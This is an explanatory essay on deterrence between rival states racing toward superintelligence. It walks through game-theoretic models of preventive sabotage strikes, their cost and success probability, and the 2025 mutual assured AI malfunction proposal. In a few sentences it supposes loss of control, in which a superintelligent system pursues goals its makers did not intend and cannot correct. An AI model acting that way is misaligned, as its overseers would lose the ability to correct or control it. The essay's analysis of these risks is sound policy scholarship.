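# How the cost and success probability of sabotage strikes shape models of AI deterrence

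## Preventive sabotage of AI projects and the two parameters

A sabotage strike on an AI project is any act by a state, from a covert cyberattack to a missile attack, that is meant to disable or delay a rival's work on advanced AI. Strategists discuss such strikes mainly as threats. If the state that is ahead in AI development (the leader) expects the state behind it (the laggard) to wreck its project before it yields any benefit, the leader may see no point in racing. Writers usually have the United States and China in mind, but the reasoning applies to any pair of rivals.

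Preventive sabotage of AI projects became widely disputed in 2025, when *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which rivals respond to any state's bid for sole dominance in AI by sabotaging its projects. Much of the debate since then has been about two parameters, the probability that such a strike succeeds and its cost to the state that launches it.

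### Why a rival's superintelligence might frighten a state

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a nearer milestone, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A rival's lead in either would not normally be a reason to attack. States live with richer or better-armed rivals, and a weaker state with nuclear weapons can feel fairly safe because no attacker can count on destroying all its weapons.

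*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence. AI systems that do AI research could build better AI researchers, which would build better ones still. This feedback, called an "intelligence explosion", could turn a short lead into a gap that no rival can close. The leading state might then find and destroy its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Either would make the rival's nuclear deterrent worthless, with no obvious way to restore it.

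Many specialists doubt that even a state with AGI could rely on disarming a well-prepared nuclear power. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the operation would be immensely complex, that nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, and that the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements and other means of delivery. Rendall and colleagues also report the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

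If Fearon is right, the laggard has much less to fear than it may suppose, but it may still strike. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whatever its actual state. A government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to vanish has the same motive to attack as one that is right. Such errors are easy to make with AI because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count it the way one counts planes or missiles.

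A laggard may also fear loss of control, meaning that a superintelligent system would pursue goals its makers did not intend and could not correct. This would harm the laggard as well as the leader. A race makes loss of control more likely if it leads developers to neglect safety. A laggard that fears only domination would be content to build superintelligence itself, whereas one that fears loss of control has reason to want nobody to build it, at least for now. A leader that also fears loss of control needs less deterring.

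Formal models often blur this difference. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a model in which a state loses as much from disempowerment by a rival as from nuclear war or a takeover by misaligned AI. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic, because states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs.

### Preventive and preemptive strikes

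A preemptive strike responds to an attack that is under way or about to begin, as Israel believed it faced from Egypt in 1967. A preventive strike aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a standard example is Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor in Iraq. *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (Gray, 2007) says that the preemptor faces a war the enemy has already decided on, while the "preventor" chooses to fight out of fear of the future. That choice involves more guesswork the further off the danger is.

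A strike on an AI project is almost always preventive in this sense, since the target is a research programme that may or may not produce a weapon. The AI debate uses the terms more loosely. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* refers to preventive sabotage, while TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a popular account of the same proposal, uses "preemptive sabotage". Lawyers and governments accept preemption far more readily than prevention, so the political damage to the attacker depends partly on which of the two the strike appears to be.

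Gray defends preventive war as an occasional option, but only if other policies look likely to fail, the danger is intolerable, the expected benefits far exceed the costs, and military success is highly probable. The last two conditions involve the same parameters as the AI debate, cost and success probability. He adds that high costs need not rule out an attack if the stakes are high enough. On the more alarming accounts, superintelligence raises the stakes about as far as they can go, so a laggard might accept odds and costs that would have ruled out most preventive attacks in the past.

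### Deterrence, credibility and equilibrium

Deterring someone means persuading them that the costs and risks of an act outweigh its benefits. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a study from the American research institute RAND, distinguishes two ways of doing this. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* gives the example of securing a car so that thieves turn to easier targets. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act feasible but threatens a penalty afterwards, such as a prison sentence.

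In the AI case, each side tries to deter the other. The laggard tries to deter the leader from racing, chiefly through denial, by threatening to make the project fail. The leader tries to deter the laggard from striking, either through denial, by hardening and dispersing its project so that a strike would probably fail, or through punishment, by promising retaliation. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) models the general choice between these methods. In its model, denial raises the probability that the defender defeats an attack, and punishment raises the attacker's costs. Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues adds reassurance, for instance through transparency or shared technology, which makes leaving the project alone more attractive.

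Whatever protects the leader's project from attack also weakens the threat of sabotage that is supposed to restrain the leader. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) concludes that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI systems away from non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage each other's projects. It is unclear whether such a middle level exists, or whether anyone could keep a project there.

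A threat must also be credible. According to Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy Deterrence* (2025), the other side must perceive both the capability and the will to carry it out, and must trust that it will not suffer anyway if it complies. Suppose a tenant kept awake by loud music upstairs threatens to cut off his neighbour's electricity. If the speaker runs on a battery, the threat fails because carrying it out would not stop the music. If the speaker needs mains power, but the only switch the tenant can reach cuts off the whole building, including his own heating, carrying out the threat would stop the music. The threat still fails, because the neighbour can see that the tenant would rather put up with the music than lose his heating.

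Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help assess whether a pattern of threats would last. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each side, such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma, a single-round game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth. Each side nevertheless does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage.

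In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting rabbits. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* applies this game to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Both sides in that standoff prefer mutual restraint and will keep to it as long as each is confident that the other will.

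The outcome that supporters of MAIM hope for is also an equilibrium. The leader holds back because it expects a strike if it races, and the laggard has no reason to strike because there is no dangerous project. This depends on what the laggard would do if the leader did race. If the laggard would rather accept its rival's victory than bear the cost of a strike, and the leader knows this, the leader has no reason to stop. Two thresholds for the probability that a strike succeeds are therefore of interest. The strike threshold is the probability at which striking becomes better for the laggard than waiting, and the deterrence threshold is the probability at which an expected strike makes racing not worth it for the leader.

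### What the two parameters measure and what they leave out

A parameter is a number that a model's builder sets, rather than a result the model produces. A conclusion depends on a parameter if a plausible change in the number would overturn it. For someone who already owns an umbrella, for example, the decision to carry it depends on the chance of rain and hardly at all on the umbrella's price.

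*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a conditional answer to its title question. It models two states that each choose to race or pause, and the size of the leader's head start affects who wins. The paper works out the cost levels at which different combinations of racing and pausing serve the states' own interests.

Strikes are similarly sensitive to cost and success probability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) first considers a nuclear standoff, where a first strike becomes less attractive as the destruction from a failed attempt grows and as the chance of disarming the enemy shrinks. The paper then argues that these deterrents are missing from a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate so completely that the loser could not retaliate. Fearon rejects this assumption about the cost of moving first. If the loser keeps a usable nuclear arsenal, the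 risk of retaliation would still discourage moving first.

The success probability, p, is the chance that a strike stops the project for the period that matters. The length of that period depends on how far behind the attacker is. A six-month delay may be a success for a laggard that is three months behind but nearly useless to one that is three years behind. p also combines several separate questions, such as whether the attack does the intended damage and whether the leader can rebuild in time, and it doesn't account for partial success.

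This all-or-nothing treatment has a reasonable defence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes, about winning a race and about catastrophe, that any more graded set of outcomes can be replaced by some single probability of a very good or very bad one without changing the conclusions. The same argument should apply to strikes, but only for one decision-maker at a time. The leader and the laggard may value a partly destroyed project quite differently, in which case no single p works for both. They may also estimate p differently, and the laggard acts on its own estimate while deterrence depends on the leader's. In addition, p does not cover whether the laggard notices the project early enough to strike.

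The strike cost, c, is the attacker's expected loss from striking, including retaliation and the risk of war. It is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A certain loss of 10 units and a 1-in-100 chance of losing 1,000 therefore give the same c, though few governments would treat sanctions and a small chance of nuclear war as equivalent. The strike cost excludes harm to the leader and to third countries. It also takes the leader's retaliation as given, although the leader has yet to decide whether and how to retaliate. That decision depends partly on whether the leader knows who attacked. Mueller notes that a large conventional attack would be obvious, while cyberattacks and other sabotage might stay covert, and the threat of punishment is much weaker when the attacker can deny responsibility.

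A further omission is the cost of doing nothing. *What Deters and Why* stresses that states nearly always compare options rather than judge one on its own merits. Its example is the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when Soviet leaders were so preoccupied with losing an allied state that they played down the risks of invading. So a high c will not deter a laggard that thinks waiting is worse.

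Treating p and c as separate numbers is convenient but probably misleading in the cases that matter most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, the threat would rest on missile attack alone, which they regard as dangerously unstable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which criticizes MAIM, makes a harsher version of the point, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. On that view, the laggard can choose a low-cost strike that probably fails or an effective one whose cost it could never accept, so a modeller who raises p while holding c fixed is describing an option the laggard does not have.

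## When a strike pays and when the threat of one deters

Suppose for now that p and c can vary independently, though this is open to doubt. A very small model is then enough to trace how each affects the two sides' choices. The leader moves first and either races or holds back. If it races, the laggard notices and either waits or strikes. Each side knows the other's payoffs, and the game ends after one round.

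If the leader holds back, both sides get 0. If the leader races and the laggard waits, the project succeeds with probability q, in which case the leader gains G and the laggard loses D. If the laggard strikes, the strike stops the project with probability p. If the strike fails, the project still succeeds with probability q. Whether or not the strike works, it costs the laggard c and does damage h to the leader.

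| Leader | Laggard | Leader's expected payoff | Laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Waits | qG | −qD |
| Races | Strikes | (1 − p)qG − h | −(1 − p)qD − c |

A strike reduces the laggard's expected loss from qD to (1 − p)qD, a saving of pqD, and costs the laggard c. So the laggard strikes if pqD > c, or equivalently if p exceeds the strike threshold, c/(qD).

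The leader anticipates the laggard's decision. Below the strike threshold, the laggard won't strike, so the leader races. Above it, the leader compares a payoff of 0 from holding back with (1 − p)qG − h from racing. It holds back if the damage h exceeds the project's remaining expected value, (1 − p)qG, which happens when p is above the deterrence threshold, 1 − h/(qG). This threshold matters only where the laggard would strike.

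Nobody has measured these quantities, so these numbers are illustrative. Let q = 0.5, D = G = 100, h = 15 and c = 10. An unopposed race is then worth 50 to the leader and −50 to the laggard. The strike threshold is 10/50 = 0.2, and the deterrence threshold is 1 − 15/50 = 0.7.

| Success probability | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | The leader races and the laggard waits | At p = 0.1 the laggard would get −55 from striking and gets −50 from waiting |
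| From 0.2 to 0.7 | The leader races and the laggard strikes | At p = 0.5 the leader gets 10 and the laggard −35 |
| Above 0.7 | The leader holds back | At p = 0.8 the leader would get −5 from racing and gets 0 from holding back |

Strikes happen in the middle region because the leader races even though it knows a strike is coming. A project with half its chance of success left is still worth more to the leader than stopping, after subtracting the damage from the strike.

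Raising c to 40 lifts the strike threshold to 0.8, above the deterrence threshold, so no strikes occur. When the success probability is below 0.8, the leader races unopposed. This includes the range from 0.7 to 0.8, where the leader would hold back if it expected a strike. Above 0.8 it holds back because the laggard would strike. If c exceeded 50, the laggard would not strike even if success were certain, and the leader would always race.

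More generally, there is a region with strikes only if c/D + h/G < q. Each fraction is the strike's cost to one side divided by that side's stake in the project. In the example, the fractions add up to 0.25 when c is 10. When c is 35, they add up to 0.5, which equals q, so the region disappears.

### Why an easier strike can mean more conflict or less

When c is again 10 and p is 0.1, the leader races and the laggard does not strike. If the laggard improves its methods until p is 0.5, the leader still races, but the laggard strikes. If p reaches 0.8, the leader gives up the race and there is no strike. The effect of raising p therefore depends on its starting and final values.

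The same holds for the leader's defences. A leader facing p = 0.8 gets 0. If it can protect its project until p falls to 0.5, it gets 10, so it has a reason to do this even though it brings on a strike that would otherwise not have happened. Further protection, to p = 0.1, ends the strikes and leaves the laggard with its full expected loss of 50. The middle level of security that Barnett and Scher look for would have to keep p above 0.7 here. Security that only left sabotage feasible could let p fall into the range where strikes happen.

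Lowering the cost of a strike, c, can lead to either an attack or deterrence, depending on the probability p that the strike succeeds. At p = 0.5, reducing c from 40 to 10 leads a laggard that would have tolerated the race to attack. At p = 0.75, the same reduction makes the laggard's empty threat credible, so the leader stops racing.

Both thresholds move with q. At q = 0.25 they coincide at 0.4, so there is no region with strikes. At q = 0.9 the region runs from about 0.11 to 0.83. As the project becomes more promising, the laggard will accept a lower chance that its strike succeeds, and it takes a higher chance to make the leader stop. If p and c stayed constant, we should expect the danger of a strike to grow as a project nears success.

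Research outside the AI debate gives some support for this kind of reversal. Signorino and Tarar (2006) built a model of deterrence and estimated it on data from two earlier studies of attempts to protect a third state from attack. They found that the chance of war does not steadily rise or fall with many of the variables, and they say earlier statistical studies had assumed that it does. So a finding that some factor made war less likely on average in past crises is weak evidence about how increasing that factor would affect a particular crisis.

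### The bargain that both sides would prefer

A strike also lowers the two sides' combined payoff. At p = 0.5 the leader gets 10 and the laggard −35, for a total of −25, compared with 0 under mutual restraint. The difference is c + h, the strike's total cost to the two sides. If the laggard paid the leader any sum between 10 and 35 to hold back, both would do better than they do with a strike. It is a puzzle why two sensible governments would not make that deal.

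In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon treats this as the central puzzle about war in general. He argues that because both sides lose something by fighting, there should be settlements that both prefer to war. He attributes preventive war to a commitment problem, in which a better deal exists but one side would later have reason to break it and nobody can force it to comply. In the AI case, the leader could take the laggard's money, pause for a year and then resume the project.

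In each period of Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state divide something worth 1. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. The rising state wins a war with probability w1 in the first period and a higher probability w2 in every later one. Both states discount future periods by a factor δ < 1 per period. War costs the declining state C.

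After the shift, the rising state will concede only as much as the declining state could expect from fighting in its weakened position. Before the shift, the most the rising state can offer is everything in the first period. The declining state attacks if this is too little, which happens when δw2 − w1 > C(1 − δ)².

As an invented example, let δ be 0.9, so that 1 per period forever is worth 10, and let C be 1. If the declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning today, fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to it. If its chance will drop to 0.2, it can expect only 0.1 per period later, so waiting is worth at most 1.9 and it attacks. If its chance will drop only to 0.55, it can expect 0.45 per period later, so waiting is worth up to 5.05 and there is no war.

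The condition rests on the strong assumptions that each state acts as one rational agent, that neither has private information, and that both agree on the odds. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and it need not expect an attack. A laggard could reason this way about superintelligence without believing that the leader would ever invade.

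Fearon also notes that the rising state may gain by limiting or giving away the sources of its new strength, and the case for a shared project starts from this point. He thinks German leaders' fear of growing Russian power in 1914 made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a more general condition. Bargaining breaks down if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what each side could secure by fighting. In a preventive war between patient states, the declining state attacks if Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the fraction of the disputed value that war destroys and Δ is the coming increase in the rising state's chance of winning.

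If war destroys a tenth of the value, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a third, the shift must exceed 50 points. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points. This is reassuring if any strike on an AI project would lead to nuclear war, but much less so for covert sabotage that destroys very little.

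Powell's condition compares the surplus with the shift in power in a single period, so the speed of the shift matters as well as its size. The same total shift, spread over many periods, might pass without war because the two sides could adjust their bargain along the way. An intelligence explosion would be close to the worst case because it would bring a large shift in a short time. Like Fearon, Powell assumes in this part of his analysis that both states are single actors with complete information.

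In Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war, the shift in power happens on its own, as it might if one economy grew faster than another, whereas the leader in AI chooses whether to pursue its project. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which states also choose, and find that what matters then is whether the rival can see the investment. If the decision to invest is perfectly transparent, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If investments can stay hidden, a state may try to complete one before its rival finds out, and the rival, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence.

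In Debs and Monteiro's model, war requires a shift in power that is worth preventing and a military investment that the rival may fail to detect. The investment must also be worth making, which means that its cost, k, must be less than δ[wT(1) − wT(0)], the discounted improvement it brings to the investing state's prospects in war. Otherwise the state has no reason to arm and its rival has nothing to prevent.

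The leader's restraint in the small model depends heavily on the laggard seeing whether the leader is racing. Suppose instead that the laggard has to choose without knowing this, and that a strike does damage h either way, because there are data centres to hit even if none of them is building superintelligence. Holding back then no longer protects the leader. If no strike comes, racing brings 50 and holding back brings 0. If a strike comes, racing brings (1 − p) × 50 − 15 and holding back brings −15. So the leader does better by racing, whatever it expects the laggard to do, unless a strike is certain to work. The laggard expects this and strikes whenever p is above 0.2. In the original model the leader held back when p was above 0.7, but here that region of restraint disappears.

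A laggard may also attack when it only suspects that the leader is racing. With c = 10 and p = 0.8, a strike is worthwhile if the laggard believes there is more than a 25% chance that the leader is racing.

Research can also fail, or take much longer than its backers hope. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), by Bas and Coe, models this for nuclear weapons programmes. One state can invest in a programme, and the other observes its progress imperfectly. In the simplest version, the programme succeeds with probability λ in each period. Without a nonproliferation deal, the observer attacks at once if N × δλ/(1 − δ + δλ) exceeds L. Here N is the share of the disputed benefits that the investing state could command with nuclear weapons, and L is what the observer gives up by fighting now rather than keeping everything until the programme succeeds.

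With illustrative values of N = 0.6, L = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, the observer attacks if λ is above about 0.11. Below that, the programme is too slow to be worth a war. The same relation holds in the small model, where the strike threshold c/(qD) falls as q rises.

In the fuller version, the programme has two stages, and the observer only sometimes learns which stage it has reached. The observer attacks if it learns that the programme is in the second stage, and may also attack if it goes long enough without learning anything. Suppose the programme has a 20% chance per year of reaching the second stage, and from there a 10% chance per year of producing a weapon. If five years pass with no signal and no weapon, the observer should think it about 59% likely that the programme is in the second stage. The observer may then attack a programme that is still in the first stage, so a sensible decision can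 lead to a war that looks mistaken in hindsight.

Bas and Coe also conclude that trying to prevent proliferation by delaying programmes or monitoring them better may encourage it. Delay, for instance, gives the observer less reason to attack, which makes it safer to have a programme. The same policy may discourage one state from proliferating but encourage another. Chicago Policy Review's summary of the work, *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, lists sabotage and the ability to attack preventively among the measures that can perversely encourage proliferation.

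The evidence in the 2016 article comes from past nuclear programmes, where a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of that progress explain most of what happened between the two sides. That is better support than most of the AI literature has, but two of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. They are that everyone learns at once when a programme succeeds, and that no war follows success. A government might keep a superintelligent system secret for a while, and a rival might attack after the system exists if it thought it could still destroy it.

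### Uncertain payoffs, divided governments and more than one round

In the small model the leader can tell whether a strike will come, but real governments have to guess. At p = 0.8 the leader gets 50 if no strike comes and −5 if one does, so it races unless it thinks the probability of a strike is at least 50/55, or about 91%. Even if a strike were certain to stop the project, the leader would race unless it thought the probability of a strike was at least 77%. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) gives the same rule for an aggressor that may face retaliation, which attacks unless the probability of retaliation is at least its gain divided by the sum of its gain and its loss.

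This standard is demanding, so strikes can occur even in the region of restraint. Suppose the leader thinks there is an 80% chance that the laggard's c is 10 and a 20% chance that it is 45, which is too high for a strike to be worthwhile. The leader races. If its beliefs are well calibrated, the laggard strikes four times out of five, even though proof that c was 10 would have deterred the leader.

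Such proof is hard to give, because a laggard with a cost of 45 would also like the leader to believe it is ready to strike. Fearon's other main explanation for war between rational states is that they have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it.

Better information doesn't always help. At p = 0.5, a leader that is sure a strike will come still races. Powell criticises models of war in which complete information always brings peace, citing Britain before the Second World War. In his reading, Britain fought because it became more confident about what Hitler wanted and was unwilling to accept it.

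Treating a state as a single actor can hide motives that make its government more or less willing to strike. Powell describes a country with two factions, where victory in war makes the ruling faction more likely to stay in power. That faction may choose war even if a settlement would be better for the country, because it prefers a larger share of a smaller total. In the small model, a political gain worth 5 from striking would lower a government's effective cost from 10 to 5 and its strike threshold from 0.2 to 0.1. A government that expected to fall after a failed attack would have a higher threshold than its country's interests imply.

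When several governments must agree on a strike, deterrence also depends on their voting rule. Aambø studies a coalition that votes on whether to retaliate. Suppose four laggards each vote for a strike with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If three votes are enough, the strike goes ahead with probability 0.95, above the 0.91 needed to deter the leader when p is 0.8. If the vote must be unanimous, the probability falls to 0.66 and the leader races. Real allies talk to each other, so their votes would not be independent and the two probabilities would be closer together. In Aambø's simulations of a four-member coalition, majority rule usually does best, because rules that make retaliation easier to trigger also make mistaken retaliation more likely.

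The assumption of a single round is harder to judge. With more time, the laggard could wait to see whether the project will succeed. At p = 0.5, an immediate strike leaves it with −35. If it could strike just before success, and only if success was coming, it would incur c half as often and expect −30. Waiting is better as long as it lowers the strike's chance of success by less than 0.1. This is one way to understand why the observer in Bas and Coe's model holds off until proliferation seems imminent. However, a laggard that waits relies on a warning that may not come.

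The leader can use extra time too, by rebuilding after an attack, so a strike may only buy a delay.

Repetition often makes cooperation easier, since each side can punish the other's misbehaviour later. Fearon explains why this may fail in the cases that worry people most. He imagines two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight an open duel. However long they expect to share the town, neither can rely on punishing a betrayal, because the victim will be dead. If superintelligence gave its owner a permanent advantage, modelling the rivalry as a single round would be a reasonable simplification. If the advantage were modest or temporary, repeated dealings should make restraint easier than a single-round model implies.

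The payoff of 0 for mutual restraint rests on two further assumptions. The first is that the laggard doesn't use the leader's pause to overtake it. If the leader expected to lose 10 by pausing, the deterrence threshold would rise from 0.7 to 0.9, and if it expected to lose 15 or more, no threat of a strike could deter it. The second is that keeping up the threat costs nothing. Powell shows that a state may prefer war to peace if the forces needed to preserve the peace are expensive enough. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. A laggard would similarly have to pay for surveillance and the means to strike for as long as the standoff lasted.

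Finally, only the laggard can strike in the small model. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply the variables from research on preventive war to AGI. They judge the probability of war to be low, but higher for an attack meant to preserve a monopoly on AGI than for one meant to prevent such a monopoly. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, argues more pessimistically that Fearon's two mechanisms, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence.

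Showing that a commitment problem exists doesn't settle this disagreement, because such a problem leads to war only when the shift in power is large compared with the cost of fighting. If Burdette and Demelash are right about where the greater danger lies, the more likely attacker is a state that has already won the race. With AGI to help it attack, that state might well have a higher probability of success (p) and a lower cost (c) than the lagging state ever did.

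## The 2025 proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction

In the small model, the leader gave up racing only when a strike was likely to work and its cost was low enough for the laggard to carry it out. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the AI superpowers are already close to that position. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They wrote the paper partly to oppose a recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that the United States start a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They argue that satellites would spot such a project and that China would not wait for it to finish.

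### The argument and its premises

The proposal assumes that one state's monopoly on superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival. Those rivals would be in danger even if the state kept control of the system, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its opponents, for instance with a devastating cyberweapon, while their nuclear deterrent still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would also make that deterrent ineffective.

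This premise concerns D, the laggard's loss if the project succeeds, rather than p or c, so the difference between the two degrees of advantage matters a good deal. If the laggard in the small model feared only subnuclear dominance and put its loss at 40 instead of 100, its strike threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

The next premise, that sabotage is relatively easy, is mainly a claim about p. Advanced AI needs very large data centres that nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still reach it, and rivals could interfere during construction. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that security at most AI companies is lax and that powerful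 states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

Part of this premise concerns the cost of a strike, c. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so a victim may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault, and the attacker might then face few diplomatic consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues do not estimate the probability of success, p. Most of their evidence shows that an attack could do damage, not that it would stop a project for the period that matters.

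From these two premises they infer that rivals will threaten sabotage and, if necessary, carry it out. This requires the saving from a strike, pqD, to exceed c, so it depends on both p and c. As support, they note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack in either case, so the examples are better evidence that governments consider preventive strikes than that they launch them.

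Hendrycks and colleagues also say that a state can expect to lose its project if any one of its rivals finds the risk unacceptable. Having more potential attackers raises the overall chance of success. If two rivals both strike, and each strike has an independent 0.5 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 0.75. But each rival would rather the other struck and bore the cost. Letting any one state strike also makes mistakes more likely, as the looser voting rules did in Aambø's simulations.

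The last step is that the threat holds both sides back. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, the Center's own short account, suggests that the threat alone could be enough. This is again mostly a claim about p, but also about what the leader believes. Hendrycks and colleagues think deterrence needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, only that "states collectively recognize their strategic situation". Even that can be demanding, since at p = 0.8 the leader in the small model had to be about 91% sure that a strike was coming.

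Mutual vulnerability also matters, because the leader has less reason to fear that the laggard will overtake it during a pause if the laggard's own project is just as easy to sabotage.

### The escalation ladder

The proposal arranges hostile acts on an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage to learn what a rival state is building. The next rungs are, in order, covert sabotage of that work, open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and physical attacks on the same facilities. The top rung is broader hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

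According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, has proposed a similar sequence for the United States to follow if it falls behind China. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and considers bombing the most dangerous option.

Climbing the ladder should raise both p and c. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate why this matters, with q = 0.5, D = 100, G = 100 and h = 15 as before.

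| Rung | p | c | Laggard's gain from striking rather than waiting | Leader's payoff from racing if it expects this strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Open cyberattack | 0.6 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Missile attack | 0.9 | 60 | −15 | −10 |

Only the threat of the missile attack would make the leader hold back, but that threat isn't credible because the laggard would be worse off if it launched the attack. The laggard prefers the cyberattack, which doesn't deter the leader from racing.

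A laggard may do better by climbing the ladder, trying covert sabotage first and launching a cyberattack only if that fails. If the attempts' outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one works is 0.72. Assuming the total damage stays at 15, the leader's payoff from racing falls to −1, so it holds back. But a failed first attempt may put the leader on guard. If this cut the cyberattack's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.5, the combined probability would be 0.65, and the leader would race.

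### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues compare their proposed measures with the nuclear powers' efforts to preserve mutual vulnerability, above all the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. They want formal understandings that states will not fortify their data centres, which would keep the probability of successful sabotage (p) high. They also want states to improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, which would raise p on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder and make missiles less necessary.

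Other measures mainly limit the danger of a strike. Each side would make its escalation ladder clear in advance, so that the other did not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. States would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. Inspections would help a rival tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets. Tighter control of chip smuggling would keep the most dangerous capabilities among states that respond rationally to threats.

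Some of these measures may work against each other. If remote sites and more precise cyberattacks reduce the cost to the laggard from 10 to 5 and the damage to the leader from 15 to 5, the strike threshold drops from 0.2 to 0.1 and the deterrence threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.9. This greatly widens the range in which the leader races and the laggard strikes. Gentler strikes are still better than violent ones if deterrence fails, but they would improve deterrence only if p rose enough to make up for the smaller damage.

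Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope that growing wealth and better relations will eventually allow a slow "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research. Several states would supervise it, accept only a low risk of losing control, and negotiate how to share the benefits.

### A description or a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims both that MAIM is how AI rivalry already works and that states should maintain and strengthen it. The first claim varies in strength. In the abstract, MAIM "already" describes the superpowers' position. In the executive summary, the superpowers are approaching it, and in an answer to a frequently asked question, it is a dynamic that may soon exist. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview from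 the same month, Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world might be later. He did not claim that China was thinking in these terms.

The weaker version is easier to defend. Data centres may well be vulnerable today, which affects p, the probability that a strike succeeds. But deterrence also needs a laggard that fears the project enough to strike and a leader that knows this, and Hendrycks conceded that these conditions were not yet in place.

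Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states prepare the means to attack other countries' AI facilities and leave their own projects exposed to attack. They deny advocating such attacks, just as analysts of nuclear deterrence were not advocating nuclear war, and this distinction is fair. The CAIS Action Fund, the Center's campaigning arm, has also published a statement urging policymakers to implement the strategy.

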